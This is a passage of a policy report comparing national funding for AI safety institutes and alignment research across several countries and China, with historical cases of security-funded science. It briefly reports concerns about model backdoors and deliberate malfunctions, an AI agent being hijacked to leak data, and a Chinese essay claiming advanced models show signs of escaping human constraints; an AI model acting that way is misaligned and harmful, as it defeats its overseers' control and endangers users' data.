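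The public justification for INESIA was less military than its parent body would suggest. According to LNE (2025), INESIA is meant to ensure national security and foster public trust. Clara Chappaz, then the AI minister, said the institute would help people "use AI in confidence." The French government's *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025), a dossier on turning France into an AI power, presents INESIA as a way to create trust.

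There is little sign that the secretariat's budget paid for a new institute. The French Senate's report on the 2025 budget describes an €8 million cut to the SGDSN, which fell on ANSSI and on Viginum, the service that tracks foreign manipulation of information online. ANSSI, one of INESIA's four members, therefore faced a cut in the institute's first year.

The SGDSN's budget rose in 2026, but the French Senate links the increase mainly to cybersecurity and foreign manipulation of information. The SGDSN was also due to gain 18 positions, while other offices funded by the same program lost 25, according to another Senate report. Some of the 18 could work on AI evaluation, but the most likely explanation is that INESIA runs mostly on its members' staff and budgets.

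These members were experienced. LNE, for example, says it has worked in the field for more than 15 years and carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems. Bringing such groups together under the SGDSN may have improved coordination and given the evaluators better access to secret information about threats. But these are changes in control, and if the work and budgets stayed the same, creating the institute was close to relabeling existing work.

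### The EU funds safety through a regulator

The EU has no separate safety institute. The European Commission's AI Office represents the EU in the international network of institutes and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate those models itself and fine their developers.

The AI Office's reported start-up budget of €46.5 million came from existing EU funds. It isn't strictly comparable with the other figures in the table, because the office also enforces the law and promotes European AI. A 2025 tender worth about €9 million is a better indication of what the EU pays for model testing. It sought outside help assessing risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Loss of control is closely related to alignment, but the contracts are for evaluating models rather than making them safer.

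The EU also funds research on safe AI through Horizon Europe, its general research program. The program has supported projects such as ELSA, a network of universities and companies working on secure and safe AI. As in the United States, such grants don't form a separate budget for alignment.

Companies pay for most of the safety work that the EU's AI Act requires, as they would under the mandatory tests proposed in Congress, and that money does not appear in public budgets. The EU could cause more safety research than a country with a larger institute and no binding rules, and still rank below it on public spending. But companies might spend the money on paperwork, or on tests they would have done anyway.

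Japanese officials summarize the EU's approach as emphasizing fundamental rights and sorting AI systems into four levels of risk. They also note that the Commission has a plan to make Europe a world leader in AI, and that in November 2025 it announced a 16-month delay to its rules on high-risk systems.

The EU would have trouble justifying the AI Office on national security grounds. Its treaties leave national security to the member states, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. These legal limits partly explain why the EU doesn't use security framing. France can still use that framing at home while the AI Office regulates the companies.

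### In Japan, the money came through a stimulus package

Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which answers to the industry ministry and the Digital Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies take part in the institute's work, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026).

Japan's AI Safety Institute started small. *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, the Cabinet Office's plan for strengthening it (2026), lists 31 staff, including people shared with other organizations, and ¥380 million (about $2.4 million) in funding from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget. The next year's supplementary budget provided ¥8.8 billion.

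The increase came partly because the institute had been doing so little security work. In *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*, a response to proposals from the ruling party, the Cabinet Office wrote that the institute lacked the staff and money to build its own tests and produced only guides for companies. It had not examined models for backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer people's opinions.

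On December 19, 2025, Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that AI was directly linked to industrial competitiveness and national security, and told ministers to aim for an institute with 200 staff, like Britain's. The order of events suggests that this security language did not bring in the money. The supplementary budget followed a November stimulus package for "a strong economy," as the Cabinet Office explains in *経済対策におけるＡＩ施策について*. A ruling-party committee that issued its own proposals the same day as Takaichi's remarks already wanted the institute to use the supplementary money to double its staff to 60.

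Japan's industry ministry gave an economic reason for spending it. In METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), officials argued that companies might hold back from using AI agents and robots if nobody could work out why one had failed. The ministry's stated goal was to increase private investment in AI. It promised concrete products for its part of the program:

- a guide to developing and using AI systems
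- a tool for assessing the risks of the newest systems
- three sets of training and test data
- a program for evaluating AI, and a scheme for certifying it

Some of these tests deal with jailbreaks and security, and others with bias, misinformation and robots. The Cabinet Office also wants the institute to test whether models can help people make chemical or biological weapons. Japan's plans therefore include a lot of evaluation and security testing but no clear program to make models pursue the goals their developers intend.

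The growth may not last, because supplementary budgets are one-off decisions. In April 2026 officials were still studying how to give the institute stable funding, which they thought might require a change in the law. They planned to have 60 staff in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, half the number Takaichi had asked for.

The institute's ¥8.8 billion was 2% of the AI money in that supplementary budget. AI governance got even less in the regular budget for fiscal 2026, with ¥1.1 billion of the ¥502.7 billion for AI (about 0.2%), according to the Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*. Three military projects in the same budget, including one on unmanned combat vehicles, received about ten times as much as governance.

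The largest item by far was ¥387.3 billion for a Japanese AI model for robots and other machines. Chen (2026), in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*, reports that a consortium led by SoftBank could receive up to ¥1 trillion for this work over five years, partly to make Japan less reliant on American and Chinese AI.

Japan plans to declare in its national security documents, in a revision due in late 2026, that it aims to be the leading AI nation after the United States and China, according to *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026). This goal frames AI as a race in which Japan is competing for third place. The accompanying investments are in automated driving and physical AI.

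Framing AI as a threat has also brought in money, mostly for cybersecurity. On November 6, 2026, the Japanese government approved ¥10 billion from its reserves to find weaknesses in official computer systems and upgrade their defenses (News On Japan, *Japan Approves 10 Billion Yen in Emergency Cybersecurity Funding*, 2026). This is very probably the $63 million package against AI-assisted attacks that Ofonagoro describes in *Japan Unveils Cybersecurity Package to Combat AI-Assisted Attacks* (2026). In that one decision, Japan provided more for defense against people using AI than the institute received in its best year.

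### Singapore, South Korea and Australia

Singapore designated a center it already funded as its AI safety institute. The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University has had a S$50 million public grant since October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The grant covers all kinds of trust technology and runs for five years, according to The Edge Markets. Nanyang Technological University's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024) dates the designation to May 2024, about 19 months after the grant began.

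Giving an existing center a new name may well have changed its work, but it can't have led to the grant. Singapore aimed to be a trusted hub for digital business. In January 2026 the government promised more than S$1 billion for public AI research through 2030, with "responsible AI" as one of the priorities, according to The Nation Thailand's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026). Alignment researchers could benefit, although "responsible AI" also covers subjects such as fairness and privacy.

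South Korea used stronger language. In May 2024 it planned an institute to secure leadership in the global AI race and to limit AI's harms, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year*. The law that now covers the institute puts it in a chapter on sound development and trust (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026).

The Korea AI Safety Institute lists responding to national security risks among its policy section's duties, while another section plans and carries out basic research. If the national budget reflects the view of AI as a race, that view has led mainly to spending on computing power and models. South Korea nearly tripled its total AI budget to 9.9 trillion won for 2026 and planned to obtain 260,000 advanced chips, according to MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025).

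Australia was the last of the seven to create an institute. It committed A$29.9 million in late 2025, as Global Government Forum reported in *Australian government releases national AI plan* (2025). Its AI Safety Institute tests new models and helps regulators respond to harms. When the minister, Tim Ayres, announced it, the government said the institute would "reinforce public confidence" in AI and the institutions that govern it.

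Some supporters of a bigger institute justify it as industrial policy instead. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (2026), an opinion article carried by QOSHE, calls for up to A$100 million a year so that Australia could lead a growing industry. That is about $2.40 per person, which would be the highest of the countries compared here.

### Spending per person

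The table below divides each annual budget by population and includes Britain and the United States for comparison. The period covered by Australia's funding is uncertain, so the table spreads it over four years, the usual span of Australian budget estimates. It treats Japan's ¥8.8 billion and the EU AI Office's start-up budget each as one year's funding.

| Rank among the seven | Annual budget | US cents per person |
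|---|---|---|
| **1. Singapore** | $7.8m | 128 |
| **2. Japan** | $55m | 44 |
| **3. Australia** | $5.0m | 18 |
| **4. Canada** | $7.2m | 17 |
| **5. EU** | $54m | 12 |
| **France, South Korea** | Unknown | Unranked |
| *UK, 2026–27* | *$81m* | *116* |
| *US, fiscal 2026* | *$10m* | *3* |

Only Singapore's first place looks secure, and even that depends on counting all of the Digital Trust Centre's work. Averaging Japan's last two supplementary budgets would reduce its figure to 23 cents. Canada's figure would rise to 35 cents if it spreads the new C$50 million over five years, as would Australia's if its money lasts two years instead of four.

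Population explains much of the per-person ranking. Singapore, Canada and Australia each spend between $5 million and $8 million a year, perhaps because an institute needs a certain number of specialists and computers regardless of the country's population. Singapore spends seven times as much per person as Canada, although the two governments fund centers of similar size. Divided by Canada's population, Singapore's budget would be about 19 cents per person, almost the same as Canada's own figure.

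### Does stronger security framing go with more money?

France has the clearest security framing of the seven countries but no identifiable budget for its institute. Singapore, Australia and Canada justify their spending mainly in terms of trust or public confidence, yet they rank first, third and fourth in spending. Japan's rank depends on an increase that officials justified mostly as economic policy. Comparing Britain with the United States doesn't show whether security framing affects funding either, since both use security language and Britain spends nearly 40 times as much per person.

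There is even less evidence on alignment research, and governments justified most of the identifiable spending on grounds of trust. The largest sum is for Japanese research on making generative AI models transparent and reliable. A list from Japan's Cabinet Office appears to show ¥4.69 billion ($29 million) for it in the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget, and the regular budget for fiscal 2026 adds about ¥800 million ($5 million). The money comes through the education and science ministry, not the safety institute, under the heading of making AI more trustworthy. Not all of the research is on alignment, since Japan's National Institute of Informatics has also worked on data for making Japanese-language models' answers safer and more appropriate. But it is closer to alignment than anything in the safety institute's spending plan.

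Canada contributed C$1 million to the Alignment Project, a British program that Australia also funds. Both governments talk mainly about trust, whereas British ministers defended the program as national security. Canada and Australia could therefore support the research without adopting Britain's reason for it.

As with the NSA's classified tests, some effects of security framing wouldn't show in these budgets. The SGDSN's own AI work could be secret, for example, and Japan plans to use security clearances to protect sensitive information at its institute.

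### What seven cases can show

The seven cases show that security framing doesn't always bring more public money and that governments can fund AI safety without it. They can't establish an average effect. France and South Korea have no usable budget figure and the EU's is for a regulator, which leaves four countries with roughly comparable institutes. Even if the country with the most security language had ranked first in funding among those four, the chance of that happening at random would have been one in four.

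The cases also aren't independent. The institutes belong to the same international network, and later ones copied earlier ones. Japan's ruling party told the government to use Britain's institute as its benchmark. Countries may resemble one another because they borrowed a policy, so each new country adds less evidence than it seems to, which comparative researchers call Galton's problem. British spending could therefore have raised Japan's budget through imitation, whatever Japan's leaders said about security.

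Other differences could hide an effect of framing or create a false one:

- **Wealth.** Singapore is much richer per person than Japan and can afford a higher figure for any public service.
- **Industry.** France and Canada have companies that build advanced models, and Japan and South Korea are paying for new ones. Those governments have commercial reasons to fund testing that Australia mostly lacks.
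- **Regulation.** The EU and South Korea have broad AI laws, which can make companies pay for work that other governments buy themselves.
- **Timing.** Singapore chose its budget in 2022 and Australia in 2025, when AI systems and the politics around them were very different.

Japan's Cabinet Office sorted the countries by method instead. In its classification, Britain and the United States build their own testing capacity, the EU and France rely on law and market rules, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea work through research communities and open-source tools. France shows that framing and method are only loosely connected, because a defense secretariat leads its institute, but the Japanese officials saw its regulatory approach as more important.

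## What has China's security language paid for?

Chinese leaders have described the risks of AI in increasingly strong terms since April 2025, but there is no public total for state spending on alignment research. In their main statements, officials and Communist Party writers promised laws, standards and warning systems but named no sum for this research. Chinese researchers are nevertheless publishing far more on the safety of advanced AI than two years ago. Most of the leading groups are at universities, so the state probably pays for much of the work. But about half of the growth came too early to be a result of the recent statements.

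### One word for safety and security

Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose one or write both. Ding's *ChinAI #343* translates it as "safety/security" in the title of a 2025 report by CAICT, a think tank inside China's industry ministry.

The word *anquan* covers far more than AI. In CSIS's *At the 25th Collective Study Session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), a translation with commentary, it refers to protecting lives and property from natural disasters. Its meaning can also vary within a single text. Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) is an essay on AI governance published in November 2026 in Qiushi, the Party's theory journal. It uses *anquan* for power grids under cyberattack, for AI that might threaten human survival, and for national security, which Qing Yuan says some countries invoke too freely.

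China is hard to compare with Britain or the United States because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security." UK AISI's name could be translated the same way before and after it changed from "Safety" to "Security," so a similar change of emphasis in Beijing might not show in an institute's title. A search of Chinese budgets for "AI *anquan*" would also return censorship and network defense along with alignment research.

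The term *guojia anquan*, "national security", is a more reliable sign of security framing. Qing Yuan uses it only once, to urge countries not to stretch the concept or put their own security above that of others. The essay therefore presents AI as a danger to humanity and treats national security framing as something other governments do. But an international relations scholar at Tongji University has argued for classifying existential risks from AI as a national security issue, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter by Beijing-based Concordia AI.

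### What Chinese leaders promised

On April 25, 2025, the Politburo, the Party's 24 most senior officials, held its first study session on AI since 2018. According to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi Jinping emphasized achieving superiority in AI and improving Chinese chips and software, but also called for new laws and risk monitoring. He described the risks as "unprecedented" and proposed systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. ChinaTalk judged this more specific than earlier policy statements.

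Xinhua's official English summary, *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), also reports that Xi called for a nationwide system to mobilize resources. Xi tied that phrase, which sounds most like a promise of money, to keeping up with new AI technology and to self-reliance. Those goals are closer to the race frame than to fear of the models.

The measures that followed were modest. *AI Safety in China* reported that lawmakers added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law without creating new legal requirements, and that a standards body issued guidelines for AI emergencies that only briefly mention the risks of the most advanced models.

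China's current five-year plan runs from 2026 to 2030. On November 3, 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, explained how it would handle AI safety in those years. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its technology department, listed four tasks, which National Business Daily (2026) reported at length:

- Write a comprehensive AI law, along with safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems.
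- Make regulation more flexible, partly through "sandboxes" where companies can try out products under supervision.
- Divide responsibility among government, industry and the public, with companies disclosing risks and reporting incidents.
- Limit the effects on jobs, privacy and mental health, including emotional dependence on AI.

Standards for the whole life cycle could matter for alignment because they could cover how developers train a model as well as how customers use it. But writing standards costs a government little, and companies pay most of the cost of meeting them. Caixin (2026) noted the next day that China still had no national law devoted to AI.

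Wang gave no figure for any of the four tasks. At the same briefing, Wang's colleague Ren Zhongbao said that the output of emerging "pillar industries" should double to more than 10 trillion yuan by the end of the plan, and that the government had already chosen 136 major projects to put new technology to use. Ren also promised "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in key technologies. These measures were part of an industrial policy, whereas securitization theorists would expect officials to justify them by pointing to a grave threat.

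By then Beijing had more reason to worry. AFP published *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) in September, after a series of AI incidents around the world. That month Concordia reported that China's AI regulator had flagged the risks of losing control of AI and of AI's use in biology. According to Sina Finance (2026), Wang argued in November that such incidents proved no country could solve AI safety alone, and called for countries to work together on standards and on sharing warnings.

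Two weeks later, Qing Yuan went further in Qiushi, writing that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", they might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But it adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay doesn't call for slowing AI down. Qiushi's website repeated the warning in a shortened version on November 27, so the editors evidently stood by it.

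*AI Safety in China* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank had earlier acknowledged that people could lose control of highly capable AI, but ranked this risk a medium-to-low priority because it thought a loss of control was unlikely to happen soon. If funding agencies shared that view, they would have had little reason to treat alignment as urgent.

Qing Yuan asked for more research on trustworthy AI, identifying risks, tracing software flaws and detecting deepfakes. Only the first two could easily include alignment. The NDRC's July 2026 plan for international cooperation, *人工智能合作发展行动计划* (2026), comes closer to alignment by promising research to make AI more interpretable, transparent and safe. This research is one of the plan's eight areas of cooperation, none of which has a budget attached.

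### Content control and cybersecurity

Much of the work that Chinese institutions label *anquan* is not alignment research. CAICT tests models on a platform called Fangsheng. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of the Chinese bodies most like the British and American institutes, the tests cover gender bias, violent content, and "public order and morality". The last category can include political censorship. In 2026 CAICT invited companies to register for new assessments, again under a name that ChinAI translates as "safety/security".

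AI agents raise several kinds of *anquan* problem at once. In March 2026 China's cybersecurity emergency team, CNCERT, warned that attackers could hijack OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, and make it leak data. It also warned that the agent could misunderstand what its user wanted, which is close to an alignment problem. A week later the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, raised a content problem, warning in its "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" that OpenClaw could spread misinformation (users call running the agent "raising a lobster"). *AI Safety in China* described both warnings.

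| Institution | Known work | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| **CAICT** | Tests for bias, violent content, and public order and morality | Content control and other evaluation |
| **CNCERT** | Warnings about hijacked agents and software flaws | Cybersecurity |
| **Ministry of State Security** | Guidance on agents that could spread misinformation | Content control and cybersecurity |
| **Shanghai AI Lab** | About a tenth of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI | Alignment research and evaluation |
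| **China AI Safety and Development Association** | Conference sessions and contacts with foreign institutes | Coordination |

The agencies' published work doesn't show what each part cost, so we can't calculate these categories' shares of spending. Content control probably has the firmest political support. The Politburo held a separate study session on the internet in November 2025, and CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) concluded that Xi saw AI more as a help than as a threat to the Party's control of online discussion. An official with that view might well fund AI that finds forbidden posts, which wouldn't help alignment.

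Training a model to refuse politically sensitive questions overlaps with alignment, because it makes the model follow its developer's intentions. Developers can use the same techniques to train a model to refuse to help with a weapon. Alibaba covered its alignment measures, its attempts to break its own models and its content screening tools in a single report. Some money for censorship may therefore improve methods that alignment researchers also use, but it is less likely to help them discover whether a model has goals of its own.

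Concordia AI's tests of advanced AI models fit this division. In May 2026 its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The tests measure how models behave, so they are only indirect evidence about what governments or companies pay for.

### The laboratories and the association

ChinaTalk noted that Xi's Politburo remarks on AI risk closely resembled documents that the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) had circulated at the Paris AI summit two months earlier. CnAISDA launched in February 2025 and describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety" and calls it a research network rather than an association.

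CnAISDA's Chinese name suggests a looser body than UK AISI. Its best-documented work is bringing people together. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. A network can rely on staff its members already pay, as France's INESIA seems to, so even a published budget for the association might show little about Chinese spending.

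The government-backed Shanghai AI Lab does more of the research. Its director also chairs a group that writes AI safety standards, and most of the group's vice-chairs come from security bodies, according to *AI Safety in China*. This gives researchers a say in the standards, along with officials whose main concern may be attacks or content. Beijing got its own AI safety hub in July 2026, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), but it is unclear who pays for it.

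State money reaches university researchers mainly through two other channels. The National Natural Science Foundation of China gives grants for basic research, while the national key research and development programs pay for larger projects on subjects the government chooses. Either could fund interpretability under a heading such as "trustworthy AI". Authors usually name their grants in the acknowledgments, so collecting Chinese papers on alignment would show which programs pay for this research, although dividing each grant among several papers would still take some guesswork.

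Funding for AI as a whole is easier to find. Caixin reported in an October 2026 headline that a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8.6 billion at seven yuan to the dollar) had already invested in a group of projects. The fund could in principle support companies that sell safety tools, but investment funds normally expect a return, which makes this one a poor fit for basic alignment research.

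### What the paper counts show

Concordia counts Chinese technical papers on "frontier AI safety", meaning the safety of the most advanced models, and identifies the research groups that wrote a substantial portion of them. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) included work on making models forget dangerous knowledge, misuse in biology and chemistry, and testing for "power-seeking". The count therefore combines alignment research with security testing and leaves out most routine cybersecurity. It also depends on Concordia's judgment of which papers are relevant.

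| Period | Papers a month | Key groups |
|---|---|---|
| **Six months to spring 2024** | Nearly 15, on average | 11 |
| **June 2025** | About 36 | Not given |
| **April 2026** | 57 | 28 |

The two later paper counts come from Concordia's July 2026 report, as described in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Twenty of the 28 groups were at universities. Since nearly all of China's research universities are public, the state probably paid many of the researchers' salaries even where they had no safety grant.

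The number of papers could have increased without any increase in funding. The later figures are for single months, and researchers often publish in bursts around conference deadlines. Researchers may also be writing faster with AI, or moving to safety from other subjects on the same salaries. If all Chinese AI research grew at a similar rate, safety's share of it would not have changed.

Private donors probably explain little of the growth. A foreign nonprofit must either register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner and send the money through that partner's bank account. Chinese donors gave 14.6 billion yuan to scientific research in 2023, but the figures don't show how much went to AI safety. Nick Corvino wrote in ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers had "basically no money". The most likely sources are therefore universities, state laboratories and companies.

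Timing is the best available test of whether official language caused the increase in papers. Monthly output rose by about 21 papers between early 2024 and June 2025, and by another 21 by April 2026. The first increase was complete within two months of the Politburo session, too soon for new grants to have produced many papers. The session could have contributed to the second increase. The NDRC's promises and the Qiushi essay came after these counts, so any effect they have on funding will appear only in later counts.

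## What happened to other sciences funded as security matters?

Governments have funded alignment research on security grounds for only a few years, too short a time to show how such funding affects a science, but older fields have longer records. In the 1960s, fear of secret nuclear tests led to funding that transformed seismology, including instruments whose openly shared data helped establish plate tectonics. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, American microbiologists received a lot of new funding, but hundreds of them said that basic research was losing out. After the Second World War, military agencies paid for nearly all academic physics in the United States, and historians still disagree about whether this changed the field's direction.

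### Seismology and the test ban

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. They needed a way to detect underground tests, but scientists weren't sure that seismographs could tell an explosion from an earthquake. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth found that Soviet and American scientists split along national lines over what the instruments could do, which theories were valid and how to interpret the data.

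American seismology had been receiving about $0.7 million a year, according to Tripathy-Lang and Bohon's *Global seismographic networks part I*. A panel advising President Eisenhower recommended $18 million a year, about 26 times as much. The panel wanted both better equipment and research on the "fundamental problems" of detecting and identifying underground nuclear tests, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for Killian*, addressed to Eisenhower's science adviser in 1959.

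The Pentagon started its Vela program that September and gave it to ARPA, as DARPA was then called. Vela Uniform, the part that dealt with underground explosions, spent $10 million in its first year and was spending at a rate of $66 million a year in the next. Bates (1961), in *Vela Uniform*, called it the country's largest project in earth science. Some of the money paid for prototype detection stations and experimental explosions, so research budgets grew by much less.

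Seismologists could use this money to work on questions they already had. An explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, while a slipping fault pushes it in some directions and pulls it in others. To tell the two apart from thousands of miles away, a seismologist has to know how waves travel through the Earth and what happens at the source of an earthquake.

Vela Uniform's most important contribution to open science was the Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network. It had 123 stations, each with the same set of six seismometers. Every record began and ended with a calibration pulse, which let researchers compare readings from any two stations. The Coast and Geodetic Survey, a civilian agency, managed the network, and a central office copied the records for American and foreign scientists.

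*The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network*, a National Academies review from about 1977, reports that the network cut inconsistencies in seismologists' calculations of fault motion from about 20% to less than 1%. The network's data also showed that the seafloor along ocean fracture zones moves as plate tectonics predicted, in the opposite direction from the one geologists had assumed. Bryan Isacks, one of the seismologists behind that work, discussed Vela Uniform's influence on the field in an interview with Barth (American Institute of Physics, 1998).

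According to *Seismograph diplomacy*, American officials presented the network to host countries as an advance in basic seismology and didn't disclose its full role in surveillance.

The network that most researchers used was also cheap. Vela Uniform contributed about $9 million to it, and American and foreign institutions contributed roughly as much. The National Academies' *Research Support History* puts total spending on seismology under the monitoring program before 1970 at $202 million, so less than 5% of the defense money went to the network.

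### When the Pentagon stopped paying

By 1967 the network was essentially complete, and Vela Uniform began to withdraw. Running the network cost less than $1 million a year, but no civilian agency had a budget for it. The National Science Foundation and the agency in charge paid part of the cost, enough to keep the stations open but not to maintain them properly.

About a decade later, three-quarters of the stations had gone five years without a visit for maintenance and calibration, and their records were starting to decline in quality. The Interior Department cut the network from one year's budget request, and the White House budget office cut it from the next. The National Academies panel asked for at least $860,000 a year to keep the network running.

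ARPA had $11 million for seismic research and arrays in 1977, nearly 13 times that sum. Defense funding for seismology fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, but it did not run out. The Pentagon needed this network less than earthquake researchers did.

Universities kept receiving about $6 million a year from ARPA until 1983, but inflation reduced its value. In 1990 Congress took money from ARPA to create a separate program for university seismologists. The National Academies reported that the program's funding was unstable from year to year and that many leading seismologists chose not to take part.

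The open network had successors, including the current Global Seismographic Network. It has more than 150 stations, and researchers around the world can download its data. Some of its sensors also help monitor the nuclear test ban, so they still serve both research and security.

### Biodefense and the microbiologists' letter

In fall 2001 somebody sent anthrax spores through the US mail. Over the next four years, the biodefense budget of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), grew almost 40-fold. NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) gives these figures, with the 2005 grant counts as estimates:

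| Fiscal year | Biodefense budget | Other NIAID budget | Biodefense grants | Other grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2001** | $42m | $1,999m | 95 | 3,242 |
| **2003** | $1,162m | $2,445m | 491 | 3,478 |
| **2005** | $1,658m | $2,646m | 887 | 3,280 |

NIAID published the figures in response to a protest. In March 2005, *Science* printed Altman, Bassler and colleagues' *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni*. Zerhouni was then the director of NIH. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers biologist, organized the letter, and 758 scientists signed it. All had received NIH grants to study bacteria or fungi, or had helped review applications for such grants.

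Scientists who petitioned the NIH objected that research on a few possible weapons was drawing money away from work that mattered more to public health. They wrote that the number of grants for model microorganisms unrelated to biodefense had fallen by 41% since 2001, UCSF (2005) reported. Model microorganisms are well-understood species that biologists use to study how microbes work in general. Down To Earth's *Obsessive compulsive funding* gave a fall of 27% for germs that aren't weapon agents. Over the same period, funding for bacteria that are rare or absent in the United States, such as anthrax, had risen fifteenfold, according to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*.

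Anthony Fauci, who directed NIAID, answered that the biodefense money was new. The institute explained in its written reply that the Bush administration had already decided to give about $1.5 billion to either NIH, the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security. If the money had not gone to NIH, university microbiologists might have received very little of it.

NIAID also criticized the letter's method. The signatories had counted grants from only four review panels, while the number of panels handling work on bacterial physiology had grown from 21 to 30. Applications could have moved to the new panels, making the old ones appear to fund less. The letter also relied on a keyword search of project summaries, and the word "plague" appears in many summaries of unrelated research.

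The periods were unequal too. According to NIAID, the letter compared the total number of grants in five years with the total in four years and four months. Even a constant rate of funding would have looked like a 13% fall. If that is what the signatories did, the 41% shrinks but doesn't disappear:

1 − (0.59 × 60 ÷ 52) ≈ 32%

### Did biodefense take the money?

The budget table is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint. Between 2000 and 2005, NIAID's non-biodefense budget grew 52%, while NIH's grew 50%. Other research on infectious disease did about as well as cancer or heart research, which didn't share an institute with biodefense.

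But those totals can't show what happened to basic research on harmless bacteria, which was the signatories' concern. NIAID answered with a graph showing that its grants for bacterial physiology rose overall when the biodefense money arrived. The graph appears to include grants paid for with that money, so grants from other funds may still have fallen.

Changes in labeling also make the comparison harder. Before 2003, the general microbiology budget paid for research on anthrax and plague. Moving that research to the biodefense budget freed general money for other microbes but made the growth in biodefense research look larger than it was. NIAID's biodefense list eventually covered more than 50 organisms, including influenza, drug-resistant tuberculosis and salmonella. Funding for salmonella research rose 270% between 2000 and 2004. Scientists who studied food poisoning could therefore benefit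 from biodefense funding, while those who studied harmless laboratory species had a weaker claim to it.

The dispute also came when NIH's budget, which Congress had been doubling, had almost stopped growing. Between 2003 and 2005, the number of NIAID grants outside biodefense fell by 198, although their funding rose 9%. NIAID blamed the rising cost of each grant, and its figures support that, since the average rose from about $426,000 to $495,000. Still, biodefense was by then 39% of the institute's budget, up from 2% in 2001. A microbiologist whose application failed in 2005 could reasonably think NIAID might have spent that money on other science, even if Congress would never have provided it for that purpose.

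Miller reported in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that 77 NIH scientists had joined the protest and that Zerhouni had agreed to meet the organizers.

### Did the military redirect physics?

Military sources supplied 96% of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954, according to figures from the historian Paul Forman cited in *Cold War Classroom* (Kaiser, 2020). These figures probably count money from the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built nuclear weapons, as military.

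In a 1987 article, *Behind Quantum Electronics*, Forman argued that this money changed the nature of American physics. Physicists could usually choose their own projects, so they believed they were independent. But military agencies chose which physicists to support, and they preferred work that might lead to better radar, communications or weapons. Over time the field moved toward techniques and devices.

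Quantum electronics, the field in Forman's title, shows how this could happen without anyone giving orders. In 1958 scientists at the Office of Naval Research thought quantum resonances were revolutionizing microwave technology, so the office asked Charles Townes, a physicist whose work led to the laser, to organize a conference on their technological uses. The organizers called the meeting "Quantum Electronics", and its subject lay on the border between physics and engineering. Townes and the Navy both got what they wanted, but Forman was concerned with the kinds of physics that had no such patron.

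Kevles reads the same history differently in *Cold war and hot physics*, arguing that physics flourished on defense money and became more diverse. Particle physics had little direct connection to weapons, but it grew alongside microelectronics, which was closely connected to them. Physicists also influenced their patrons, using a science advisory committee created in 1951 to gain access to the White House and help speed up the missile program.

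Kevles's main objection to the word "redirected" is that there was no course physics would otherwise have followed. Every patron, whether a university, a foundation or an electrical company, has interests that affect which questions physicists ask.

Forman and Kevles could agree on every budget figure and still disagree. Forman needs some idea of what physicists would have studied without the military, but there is hardly anyone to compare them with when 98% of the money comes from one kind of source. Kevles avoids that difficulty by treating a science as whatever its practitioners do, but then nobody could ever show that a patron had misdirected it. The microbiologists' approach seems more useful than either, despite their flawed count, because they named a particular kind of research and tried to find out whether it was losing grants.

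Audra Wolfe, who wrote a history of Cold War science, later proposed in Berfrois that the Cold War be treated as a total war that affected every part of American life. On that view, physicists with civilian grants would not have been a clean baseline either.

### What carries over to alignment

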